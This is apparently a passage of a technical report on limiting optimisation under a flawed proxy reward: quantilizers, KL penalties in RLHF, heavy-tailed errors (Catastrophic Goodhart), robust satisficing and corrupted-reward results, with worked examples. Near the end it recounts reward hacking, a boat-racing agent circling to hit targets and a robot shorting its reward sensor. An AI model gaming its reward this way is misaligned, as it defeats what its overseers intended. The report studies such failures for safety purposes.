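The best q also depends on how much the proxy utilities differ. If the ten utilities ran from 5.05 to 5.50 in steps of 0.05, the threshold t would be 4.875 at the same budget. Every action's utility would exceed t, so the agent would do best to imitate D. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent with a flat utility function can lose by departing from D but has nothing to gain.

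### Why the very top stays in

A quantilizer can still choose the highest-rated actions, even though their ratings are the most likely to result from a large error. In the AI Safety Camp group's simulation, an agent would benefit from skipping them.

Under the budget used here, the adversary may put hidden loss on any action, regardless of its score, and the worst hidden loss depends only on the density ratio. If the agent drew from actions 7, 8 and 9 instead of 8, 9 and 10, the worst hidden loss would still be 1.33, but expected proxy utility would fall from 9 to 8, giving a guarantee of 6.67. If it drew only from actions 8 and 9, with equal probability, the density ratio would rise to 5 and the guarantee would be 6.5.

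An answer in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* makes the more general point that the shape of the policy depends on how closely the proxy is assumed to track true utility. If the approximation is assumed to get worse faster, cutting off the top of the distribution can be the best policy.

### The option of doing nothing

Even the best available guarantee may be bad, so Taylor's 2016 formulation lets the agent decline to act, which has a utility of zero. The agent chooses the probability x that it acts and the policy p that it follows if it acts. Its guarantee is then x × G(p).

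The guarantee is largest at x = 1 if the highest available G(p) is positive and at x = 0 if it is negative, so the agent either follows the quantilizer or does nothing. It has no reason to act half the time, because that would halve the expected gain along with the expected harm.

At k = 0.4, the agent with ten actions has a guarantee of 7.67, so it acts. Now suppose each action also lowers utility by a known amount, 8, so proxy utilities run from −7 to 2. The 0.3-quantilizer has an expected proxy utility of 1, but it guarantees only −0.33, so the agent does nothing. A maximiser would take action 10, which has a proxy utility of 2 but a guarantee of −2.

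Adding a constant to U changes no decision when the agent must act, since it shifts every guarantee equally. But if the agent can also do nothing, the constant can change whether it acts. The designers therefore have to measure utilities relative to inaction, and they have to be right that inaction carries no hidden loss.

### A cap or a penalty

Designers can state the problem in two ways. They can cap the density ratio at some number r and let the agent maximise expected proxy utility within the cap, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/r. Or they can let the agent maximise

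E_p[U] − k × max p(a)/D(a),

which charges it k for each unit of the largest density ratio. Kosoy describes the two forms as almost equivalent, because both look for policies that cannot gain expected proxy utility without risking more hidden loss.

If a policy is best under the penalty and its largest density ratio is r, it is also best under a cap of r. Any other policy within that cap would have a penalty no larger than the first policy's, so if it had higher expected proxy utility, it would also have scored higher under the penalty.

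Replacing the cap with a penalty relies on diminishing returns from raising the cap. The agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the best policies for two different caps. This mixture's expected utility would be the average of the two policies' expected utilities, and its density ratio would be no more than the average of the two caps. The best policy for the average cap is therefore at least as good as the mixture, so each further increase in the cap gains the agent no more per unit than the last.

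In the example, raising the cap from 2.5 to 3.33 lets the agent go from q = 0.4 to q = 0.3. Expected proxy utility rises from 8.5 to 9, a gain of 0.6 per unit of density ratio. Raising the cap from 3.33 to 5 increases expected proxy utility from 9 to 9.5, a gain of only 0.3 per unit. With a penalty of k = 0.4 per unit, the agent accepts the first increase but not the second, so it stops at q = 0.3. It would also stop there for any other k between 0.3 and 0.6. At k = 0.3, every q from 0.2 to 0.3 is equally good under the penalty, whereas a cap selects one of them.

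To set a cap, the designers must decide what multiple of D's hidden loss they would tolerate, but they do not need to know how large that loss is. If they would tolerate five times the loss, they set q to 0.2. To set the penalty, they instead need an estimate of k, from which they calculate q.

### Why adding log D to the utility is not enough

A simpler way to combine imitation with maximising is to take the single action with the highest value of

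U(a) + λ log D(a),

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight on imitation. The second term lowers the score of actions that are rare under D. It looks like a penalty for unusual behaviour, but it does not provide the quantilizer's guarantee.

The agent still takes one action with certainty, so its density ratio on that action is 1/D(a). Letting it choose a probability distribution would make no difference, since an agent that maximises an average score never needs to randomise. Increasing λ may change which action the agent takes, but it won't make the agent randomise.

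With ten actions, log D is the same for each, so the agent takes action 10 and guarantees 6 at k = 0.4. If we divide each action into 1,000 versions that differ only in a trivial detail, such as the millisecond at which the agent places a trade, each version has probability 0.0001 under D. The agent still picks one version of action 10, but the adversary can put a hidden loss of 0.4/0.0001 = 4,000 on it, so the guarantee falls to −3,990. The 0.3-quantilizer still guarantees 7.67 because it spreads its probability over all the versions of actions 8, 9 and 10.

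As the actions are divided more finely, the probability D gives each one approaches zero. Carey points out that when the actions form a continuum, the performance of any pure policy is therefore unbounded below. To his knowledge, all published methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning were variations on such a weighted sum. They were not designed to handle errors in the reward, and using them for that purpose can lead to arbitrarily severe losses. To avoid this, a penalty has to depend on how the agent spreads its own probability, as well as on D.

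## Penalising departure from a reference policy

A quantilizer caps the density ratio. Developers who train language models usually rely on a softer restraint, in which the agent maximises

E_p[U] − λ KL(p‖D), where KL(p‖D) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/D(a))

and λ is a positive number that sets the price of departing from D. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, U is the reward model's score and D is the language model as it was before this stage of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common way to keep a model close to behaviour on which its reward model is accurate, and notes that the penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

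The KL divergence is the average of log p minus the average of log D, both taken under p. The weighted sum U + λ log D contains only the log D term, so it never makes the agent randomise. The log p term lowers the score of any policy that concentrates its probability on a few actions, so an agent with a KL penalty spreads its choices.

### The exponential policy

The best policy under this penalty is

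p*(a) = D(a) exp(U(a)/λ)/Z, where Z = E_D[exp(U/λ)].

To see why, solve this equation for U(a), which gives U(a) = λ log(p*(a)/D(a)) + λ log Z. Substituting into the agent's objective gives, for any policy p,

E_p[U] − λ KL(p‖D) = λ log Z − λ KL(p‖p*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore largest at p = p*, where it equals λ log Z.

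In the example with ten actions and λ = 1, each action is about 2.7 times as likely as the one ranked just below it. The agent takes action 10 with probability 0.63, action 9 with probability 0.23 and action 8 with probability 0.09. Action 1 still has a probability of about 0.0001. The expected proxy utility is 9.42 and the KL divergence is 1.26, so the objective is 8.16. The agent's policy approaches D as λ grows, and approaches one that maximises U as λ shrinks to zero.

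Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, reached this formula without assuming any error in U. Their agent starts with a default policy and stops short of the maximum to limit the information processing needed to change that policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models the training of language models as the same kind of exponential reweighting and finds that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward. λ is also hard to choose. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty ties the agent to D, which may perform poorly, while a weak one lets it exploit mistakes in the proxy.

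### The adversary behind the penalty

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that an agent with a KL penalty acts as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can reduce the utility of any action but pays a price that grows exponentially with the reduction. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, restate that price as a limit on what the adversary may do:

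E_D[exp(C/λ)] ≤ 1.

The proof takes two steps. For any hidden loss C within this limit,

E_p[C/λ] − KL(p‖D) = E_p[log(exp(C/λ) D/p)] ≤ log E_D[exp(C/λ)] ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. So the adversary can do at most λ KL(p‖D) of damage. It can also do exactly that much, by setting C(a) = λ log(p(a)/D(a)). Then exp(C/λ) is the density ratio, whose average under D is 1, and the average of C under p is λ KL(p‖D). The guarantee is therefore

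G(p) = E_p[U] − λ KL(p‖D),

which is exactly what the agent maximises.

This adversary has to make some actions better than the proxy indicates. If every hidden loss were zero or more, exp(C/λ) would be at least 1 everywhere, and the limit would allow no loss at all. If the limit were on the mean loss, the adversary could do unlimited damage by making some actions better to offset losses on others. The actual limit prevents this because exp(C/λ) never falls below zero, so improving an action a frees at most D(a) of the budget.

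In the ten-action example, the adversary lowers action 10 by 1.84 and action 9 by 0.84, and raises all the others, including action 1 by 7.16. Every action is then worth 8.16. Ortega and Lee proved that, at the solution, the adversary always leaves the agent indifferent between its actions.

The limit also implies that U does not overrate actions on average under D, which designers may be unable to promise. They can replace the 1 with a larger number B, which lowers every policy's guarantee by λ log B but doesn't change which policy is best.

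### Four earlier results and what connects them

Brekelmans and colleagues bring together several papers that link penalties to adversaries in different ways. Ortega and Lee considered a single decision and the KL divergence. Husain and colleagues (2021) covered sequences of decisions and any convex penalty, but did not describe the set of reward functions for which the agent has a guarantee. Derman and colleagues (2021) instead started from a set of reward changes that the agent should withstand and derived the penalty from it. They also considered changes in how the environment responds to actions. For the KL penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues obtain a larger set of rewards than Derman and colleagues do, although the worst case is the same.

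Eysenbach and Levine (2021) studied a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. This reward differs from a KL penalty with a uniform D only by a constant, so it produces the same policy, but the constant changes the guarantee. Without D, the adversary's limit becomes Σ exp(C(a)/λ) ≤ 1. Ten actions with no hidden loss give a sum of 10, so the limit excludes even the case in which the proxy is right. In the example, the entropy objective is worth 10.46, more than the proxy utility of any action, because it covers only adversaries that make the actions better. Eysenbach and Levine's analysis also suggested that a stronger entropy reward could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues remove that conclusion by putting D back into the limit.

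Their own contribution includes a formula for the worst-case change in reward for any policy, optimal or not, under a family of divergences. They illustrate it with an agent that crosses a grid to collect a reward of 5 and loses 1 if it steps into water. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

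### Rare actions

The KL adversary and the mean-loss adversary differ most on actions that D seldom takes. Suppose D takes an action with probability one in a million. Under the KL limit, exp(C/λ) can be at most a million on that action, so its hidden loss is at most

λ log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8λ.

With a mean-loss budget, the adversary can put a loss of 1,000,000k on the same action. The largest loss it can impose grows in proportion to the action's rarity, while the KL adversary's grows only with the logarithm of that rarity.

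Suppose D also takes an eleventh action once in a million times, with a proxy utility of 25 and a hidden loss of 1,000. With λ = 1, the agent multiplies that action's probability by exp(25), or about 72 billion, and takes it about 95% of the time. The penalty for departing from D is at most 13.8, which is less than the gain in proxy utility of about 15 over the next best action. A 0.3-quantilizer takes the eleventh action about 3 times in a million, for an expected hidden loss of about 0.003.

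The KL penalty does better than quantilization if the errors are as limited as assumed. With the original ten actions and the KL adversary at λ = 1, the exponential policy guarantees 8.16 and the 0.3-quantilizer 7.80. Against a mean-loss budget of 0.4, the exponential policy guarantees 6.89, compared with 7.67 for the quantilizer.

### Limiting higher powers of the hidden loss

Designers can also choose something between these two adversaries. Suppose hidden losses are non-negative and

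E_D[C^m] ≤ k^m, for some m ≥ 1.

When m = 1, this is the limit on the mean. With a higher m, large losses use up the budget faster, because doubling the loss on one action makes that action use 2^m times as much of it.

Let t be the number that solves E_D[max(U − t, 0)^m] = k^m. As with the mean-loss budget, the adversary can afford to lower every higher-rated action to t, so no policy can guarantee more. The following policy does guarantee t:

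p(a) ∝ D(a) × max(U(a) − t, 0)^(m−1).

For m = 1, this policy is the quantilizer if the last factor is read as 1 for actions with U(a) > t and 0 for the rest. For m > 1, when the adversary raises C(a) slightly, it does damage in proportion to p(a) and uses budget in proportion to D(a) C(a)^(m−1). It does the most harm when the ratio of damage to budget is the same for every action whose utility it lowers, since otherwise it could do more by moving budget between actions. Under the policy above, the ratio is the same when C(a) = max(U(a) − t, 0). The adversary's best reply is therefore to lower every utility above t to t, which leaves the agent with a utility of t.

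In the ten-action example with m = 2 and t = 7, actions 8, 9 and 10 exceed the threshold by 1, 2 and 3, so the agent takes them with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The corresponding budget satisfies k² = (1 + 4 + 9)/10 = 1.4, so k is about 1.18. At this budget the policy guarantees 7, compared with 6.84 for the 0.3-quantilizer and 6.26 for always taking action 10.

Keeping k at 1.18 and changing m gives:

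| m | Guarantee, t | Action 10 | Action 9 | Action 8 | Actions 7 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.63 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 each |
| 2 | 7.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.51 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee rises with m because, for the same k, limiting a higher power leaves the adversary fewer options. When m is very large, the limit effectively means that no action has a hidden loss above k. The adversary can then impose a loss of k whatever the agent does, so caution does not reduce the loss and the agent maximises U.

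These policies also correspond to penalties. The worst damage against a policy p is

k × (E_D[(p/D)^α])^(1/α), where α = m/(m − 1).

For m = 2 this is k√(1 + χ²), where χ² = E_D[(p/D)²] − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. An agent that maximises U minus a multiple of χ² itself also follows a policy with m = 2, since under either penalty the best policy has the highest expected proxy utility for its χ². More generally, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same family from a cap on the Rényi divergence of order α, which is (1/(α − 1)) log E_D[(p/D)^α]. As α → ∞, this becomes a cap on the largest density ratio, which is the quantilizer's constraint.

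The exponential policy is a limiting case too. If t = −(m − 1)λ, the policy is proportional to D(a)(1 + U(a)/((m − 1)λ))^(m−1), which approaches D(a) exp(U(a)/λ) as m grows. This requires the budget k to grow with m, because with a fixed k the policy approaches maximisation instead.

### Errors with heavy tails

The KL guarantee requires E_D[exp(C/λ)] to be finite, so it does not cover some common kinds of error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If hidden loss has such a distribution under D, the expectation is infinite however large λ is.

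*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail badly if the proxy utility of actions drawn from D is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high expected proxy utility and a KL divergence from D arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly as D does but occasionally takes an action with an enormous proxy utility.

Suppose the chance that an action drawn from D has a proxy utility above x is 1/x³, for x above 1. The agent could raise the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100, which adds about 15 to expected proxy utility at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If errors in the proxy account for the enormous scores, true utility stays about where it was under D. Kwa and colleagues call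 this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the first policy and about 100 million for the second, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage the second far more.

The result can be very different when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the error and true utility are independent, both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit. They also give a counterexample without independence, in which the proxy is unbiased at every level of true utility but its errors occur only where true utility is ordinary. Selecting for very high proxy scores then selects actions with ordinary true utility and large errors.

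It is less clear how often the failure occurs in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails, including on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for such a large departure from the reference policy. However, they could not search all possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. A model with a limited output length has finitely many responses, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can be close enough to cause the same problem.

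The theorem also does not show that training will find the harmful policies. The penalised objective has no maximum in the heavy-tailed case, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues expect trouble when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do. In their informal model, the agent can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severely it does so. Once severe exploitation yields huge rewards, the agent loses less reward by giving up some quality than by exploiting the proxy less often.

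Bounding the reward prevents the divergence to infinity but can introduce another error. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond some level of profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses, although these may matter most to its owner.

Zhang and colleagues replied to this result in 2026 with a different penalty. They consider tails that fall roughly like exp(−x^θ), where θ below 1 means heavy tails, and prove that a fixed Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits how far expected reward can rise above its level under D. The same inequality limits expected hidden loss when applied to that loss. They also study drawing n responses from D and keeping the one with the highest score, which raises expected reward at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), apart from constants. This method cannot make any response more than n times as likely as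 it is under D, so it shares the quantilizer's main safeguard.

Bounding expected hidden loss does not ensure that selection is useful. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that, like a quantilizer, samples from D only among actions whose proxy utility exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavier tails, expected true utility returns to its average under D as the threshold rises, so the agent avoids the worst outcome but gains nothing from extreme selection.

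### Robust control limits a different distribution

In robust control, a method from engineering and economics, the KL divergence limits how far the adversary can distort probabilities, as it did for the sets of priors described earlier. In the approach that Hansen and Sargent describe, the agent has a model of how likely each outcome is, and an adversary can replace the model with a worse one at a cost of ξ times the KL divergence between them. The value of an action is then

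−ξ log E[exp(−U/ξ)],

where the average is over outcomes under the original model. The worst model multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−U/ξ), so it favours bad outcomes. An agent with a KL penalty on its policy multiplies the probabilities of its own actions by exp(U/λ), which favours good ones.

For example, one action yields utility 10 or 0 with equal probability, and another yields 4 for certain. With ξ = 5, the adversary raises the chance of the bad outcome to 0.88, the gamble is worth 2.83, and the agent takes the certain 4. With ξ = 20, the gamble is worth 4.38 and the agent takes it. Under a KL penalty on the policy, the agent's choice depends only on each action's average utility. If D gives the two actions equal probability and λ = 1, the agent takes the gamble 73% of the time, because its average utility is 1 higher. The agent would choose the first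 action just as often if it yielded 5 for certain.

Ortega and Braun derive both rules from one expression by changing the sign of a parameter. The parameter is positive for choices the agent controls and negative for an environment the agent treats as hostile. When the adversary is weak, the robust value is approximately the mean utility minus the variance divided by 2ξ. Uncertainty about outcomes therefore lowers the robust value, whereas a penalty on the agent's policy lowers the value of unfamiliar behaviour.

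Protection against a wrong model need not change the decision. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) combines every possible prior with a statistical model that may be wrong by up to a fixed KL divergence, and proves that the best rule is an ordinary minimax rule with an exponentially increased loss. Because the possible errors are symmetric, the best large-sample decisions for estimation and for whether to adopt a treatment are the same as if the model were right, however large the permitted error. By contrast, a KL penalty on an agent's policy changes the decision unless all the actions that D might take have the same proxy utility.

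### Choosing a penalty by its adversary

Nearly every reasonable penalty is optimal against some adversary. The convex duality that Brekelmans and colleagues use applies to any convex penalty, and Ortega and Lee observe that every policy optimises some objective. So a proof that a penalty is a minimax rule gives designers little reason to adopt it unless they also have grounds for thinking that the proxy's errors lie within the adversary's limits.

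The derivation still helps designers, because it turns a question about how strongly to penalise an agent into a question about the proxy. In the earlier example, D takes an action once in a million times, and that action has a hidden loss of 1,000. For the KL limit of 1 to allow that loss, λ must be at least 1,000/13.8, or about 72. Among the original ten actions, the agent would then take action 10 only about 13% more often than action 1, which is close to imitation. The penalty has to be this strong because the same λ also lets the adversary put a loss of up to 167 on an action that D takes one time in ten. A mean-loss budget of only 0.001 covers the rare disaster and leaves the adversary at most 0.01 on the common action. Designers who fear rare disasters but trust the proxy on ordinary behaviour have reason to cap the density ratio, while a KL penalty suits a proxy whose errors grow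 slowly as actions become rarer under D.

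## How the adversary's budget fixes the policy, and when the rules agree

After designers choose which kind of error to guard against, they must also say how much of it they expect. If they assume a limit on the average hidden loss under D, the size of that limit determines how many of the top-rated actions the agent should draw from.

### From maximising to imitation

In the example with ten actions, the best policy draws evenly from the actions rated above the threshold t, which solves E_D[max(U − t, 0)] = k. As the budget k grows, t falls, and each time it passes a whole number one more action joins the draw. When t reaches 10 − n, the top n actions exceed it by 1, 2, …, n, so k = n(n + 1)/20. This gives the following ranges:

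| Budget k | Actions the agent draws from | q | Guarantee at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10 only | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 9 and 10 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 8 to 10 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 7 to 10 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 6 to 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3.6 to 4.5 | 2 to 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4.5 and above | all ten | 1 | 5.5 − k at every k |

Where two ranges meet, both policies have the same guarantee. The guarantee falls fastest when the budget k is small. Raising k from 0 to 0.1 lowers it from 10 to 9, while raising k from 4.5 to 4.6 lowers it only from 1 to 0.9. Each extra unit of budget lowers the guarantee by 1/q, and q is small when the agent concentrates on a few actions. If the agent can also do nothing, for a utility of 0, it should stop acting once k exceeds 5.5.

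Maximising remains the best policy at small budgets only because D gives action 10 a probability of one in ten, which limits the loss the adversary can assign to that action. If D instead covers a continuum of actions whose proxy utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the threshold equation becomes (10 − t)²/20 = k, and the agent draws from the top fraction q = √(k/5). Maximising is then no longer the best policy at any positive budget. Quadrupling the budget doubles q, and the agent imitates D once k reaches 5.

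### Starting from a target

Designers may have little idea how large the budget k is but know what result they would accept. They can then set a target for expected true utility and choose the policy that still reaches it under the largest budget. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this approach robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that secures a good-enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

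Let r be the largest density ratio of a policy p. The policy reaches a target τ as long as E_p[U] − kr ≥ τ, so the largest budget it survives is

(E_p[U] − τ)/r.

For any given r, a quantilizer with q = 1/r has the highest expected proxy utility, so we need to consider only quantilizers. The largest budget at which a quantilizer still meets the target τ is q(E_p[U] − τ). If it draws from a whole number of actions, this equals the sum of D(a)(U(a) − τ) over those actions. Actions rated above τ increase the sum, and actions rated below τ reduce it. The best policy therefore draws from exactly the actions rated above τ, and the largest budget at which it meets the target is E_D[max(U − τ, 0)].

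With a target of 7.5, always taking action 10 meets the target for budgets up to 0.25. The largest tolerable budget is 0.4 for the 0.2-quantilizer, 0.45 for the 0.3-quantilizer and 0.4 for the 0.4-quantilizer. Imitation misses the target even if the proxy is perfect. The 0.3-quantilizer is also the maximin policy for k = 0.45, where its guarantee is exactly 7.5. The threshold equation therefore gives both the guarantee for a known budget and the largest tolerable budget for a known target. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that classical robust optimisation problems can in general be rewritten in this way, as a search for the largest uncertainty set that still allows a given target.

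People have argued heatedly over whether the two approaches really differ. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, a version of robust satisficing for cases in which nobody can say how large the errors might be. His *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult* (2012) distinguishes how bad the worst case is from how wrong a model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, and says that the two analyses sometimes recommend the same policy and sometimes do not. A critical website, *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, argues that info-gap's robustness model is really a maximin model and examines errors only locally, around an initial estimate. Ben-Haim replies that the range of errors covered may be small or large, and that the analyst has to judge whether it is large enough.

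For an agent with a mean-loss budget, both sides are partly right, because the mathematics is the same but the designers supply different inputs. A budget of 0.4 leads to the top three actions, and a target of 6.5 leads to the top four. The recommendations match when the target lies in the range of guarantees for the set of actions that the budget leads to.

Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to succeed. Here, the policy that guarantees the target up to the largest budget always has the best chance of guaranteeing it, whatever probabilities the designers assign to different values of k.

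Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities. Policy analysts who use this method often run a model under many combinations of assumptions (1,611 in one study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies) and favour policies that do acceptably across a wide range of them. Measuring the width of that range looks much like assigning probabilities, which the method is supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may be answerable. The worry does not arise for budgets under D, because every error allowed at k = 0.4 is also allowed at k = 0.45, so surviving the larger budget is better no matter how likely each error is.

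They also ask why anyone should settle for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. In the ten-action example, settling lowers the guarantee only slightly. With a target of 6, the agent draws from the top four actions. If the budget is only 0.4, this policy guarantees 7.5, and the best possible guarantee is 7.67.

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, give two robust rules for pursuing a target when an agent searches for a good setting and an adversary shifts whatever setting it picks. They point out that experts can often name a satisfactory result more easily than a limit on the adversary. One rule maximises the shift that a setting can withstand while still meeting the target. The other minimises fragility, the rate at which the result may fall below the target as the shift grows.

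Applied to hidden losses, the fragility of a policy is the smallest number κ for which

E_p[U] − br ≥ τ − κb, for every budget b.

For very large b this requires κ ≥ r, and for b = 0 it requires E_p[U] ≥ τ. The least fragile policy is therefore the one with the smallest density ratio among those that meet the target when the proxy is right. With a target of 7.5, that is the 0.6-quantilizer, which averages exactly 7.5 in proxy utility. Any hidden loss on its actions puts it below the target, but its guarantee falls by only 1.67 per unit of budget, compared with 3.33 for the 0.3-quantilizer. Above a budget of 0.9, the 0.6-quantilizer has the higher guarantee. Designers who must reach the target should choose the policy that still meets it at the largest budget, while those who fear very large errors may prefer the less fragile policy.

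The target also affects what counts as robust. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tests search methods on a surface with several hills, where the most robust satisfactory point is far from the highest peak. A method that ignored the target wrongly settled on the widest hill.

### Errors in both directions

Under the budgets so far, hidden gains cannot offset hidden losses. A hidden gain is the amount by which the proxy underrates an action. For example, human traders may spend part of the day checking colleagues' orders for mistakes. A proxy based on profit ignores this checking, and an agent that drops it loses the value it provided.

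Carey considers the case where the designers limit only the signed average, so that gains on some actions can offset losses on others. The best policy then depends on whether gains or losses have their own limit.

Suppose the proxy can overrate an action without limit but never underrates one by more than g. Adding g to every hidden loss makes all the losses non-negative and keeps their average under D to at most k + g. The agent then faces the earlier problem with a budget of k + g, and its guarantee is g plus the threshold for that budget. Carey extends Taylor's proof to show that a quantilizer is still optimal here. With k = 0.4 and g = 0.4, the effective budget is 0.8, so the agent should draw from the top four actions, which guarantees 6.5 + 0.4 = 6.9. If g is 4.1 or more, it should imitate D, which guarantees 5.1.

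The answer changes if hidden losses cannot exceed c but hidden gains can be of any size. The adversary can then put a loss of c on every action except the one the policy neglects most, and keep the average loss under D at k by putting an enormous gain on that one. A quantilizer that never takes the lowest-rated action loses the full c. Taking action 10 every time would be better, because it also loses c but has the highest proxy utility. Imitation takes every action as often as D does, so it also receives the gain and loses only k.

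To see that nothing in between can do better, let λ be the policy's lowest density ratio. We can write the policy as p = λD + (1 − λ)p′, where p′ never takes the most neglected action. If c is larger than k, the guarantee is

G(p) = λ(E_D[U] − k) + (1 − λ)(E_p′[U] − c).

This is a weighted average of imitation's guarantee and a number no higher than the maximiser's, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. With ten actions and k = 0.4, imitation guarantees 5.1 and maximising guarantees 10 − c. The agent should maximise if c is below 4.9 and imitate if c is above it. The 0.3-quantilizer guarantees only 9 − c.

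Carey states in this theorem that both figures are upper bounds on what any policy can guarantee. That is too strong, because at c = 3 the maximiser guarantees 7, which is more than imitation's 5.1. His proof supports only the larger figure as an upper bound, but that is enough for his conclusion that the best policy is either maximising or imitation.

If gains and losses are both unbounded, Carey proves that imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than D does and another less often. Against the 0.3-quantilizer, the adversary can make action 10 worse by 1,000 and action 1 better by 1,000. The average under D stays the same, but the agent loses 333, and larger changes would increase the loss without limit.

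Taylor's limit on the average absolute error rules this out, because making action 1 better by 1,000 then uses 100 units of budget instead of freeing 100.

Choosing a budget therefore means making a substantive claim about the reference behaviour. Someone who claims only that the proxy is about right on average for human behaviour is asserting a signed limit. To justify quantilizing, they must also believe that the proxy does not miss very large benefits of people's ordinary actions, or at least that its average absolute error is small. This is harder to believe when the agent has a wide-ranging role than when it has a narrow task.

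Some loss is unavoidable even when the limit is on a higher power of the error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, with an average squared error of ε, every learning method has a regret of order √(Cε) under some allowed true reward, where C is larger when the data cover the relevant choices less well.

### A cap on the loss from any one action

Now suppose hidden losses are non-negative and average at most k under D, and the designers also know that no single action has a hidden loss above c. Let t be the usual threshold for k. The best guarantee is then

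the larger of (best U − c) and t.

The agent can guarantee the first number by maximising and the second by quantilizing, but it cannot guarantee more than the larger of the two, v, because the adversary can lower every action rated above v to v. This lowers no action by more than c, since v is at least the best U minus c, and it stays within the budget, since v is at least t.

At k = 0.4 in the ten-action example, t is 7.67 and maximising guarantees at least 10 − c. The agent should therefore maximise when c is below 2.33 and use the 0.3-quantilizer when c is above that. For example, at c = 2 the maximiser guarantees 8. The policy switches directly from one to the other, without using the 0.2-quantilizer in between.

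A cap therefore helps only if it is small compared with what the agent would give up by quantilizing. If utilities have a fixed range, there is always some cap. For example, if both U and V lie between 0 and 10, no hidden loss can exceed 10, but with that cap, maximising guarantees only 0.

If the cap is the only limit, the agent should maximise U, since caution cannot reduce the loss. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, considered a small uniform limit of this kind but rejected it because it did not hold in any of the cases that concerned them. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. In another example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the highest possible reading. The proxy is badly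 wrong in these cases, but only in a few places.

### Counting corrupted states

Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the number of places where the proxy may be wrong, but let the error there be as large as the scale permits. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. In this report's notation, each state has a true reward V between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a reward U that matches V except in corrupted states. They measure the agent's regret relative to an agent that knows the true rewards.

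Everitt and colleagues prove that if corruption is unlimited, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst policy. For every possible set of true rewards R, a different pattern of corruption can make another set, 1 − R, look the same to the agent. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, and its average true rewards in the two add up to 1, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. For example, the robot cannot tell whether the shower is overrated or the shower is as good as it seems and baking cakes is overrated.

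They then assume that at most a share x of the states is corrupted. They also make the environment easy by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that for every number s between 0 and 1, at most a share s of the states has a reward below s. At least half the states must therefore have a reward of 0.5 or more.

Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward can have almost the largest possible regret. So can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. If it cannot find out which states are corrupted, it usually ends up preferring one particular state, which may have the lowest true reward of all.

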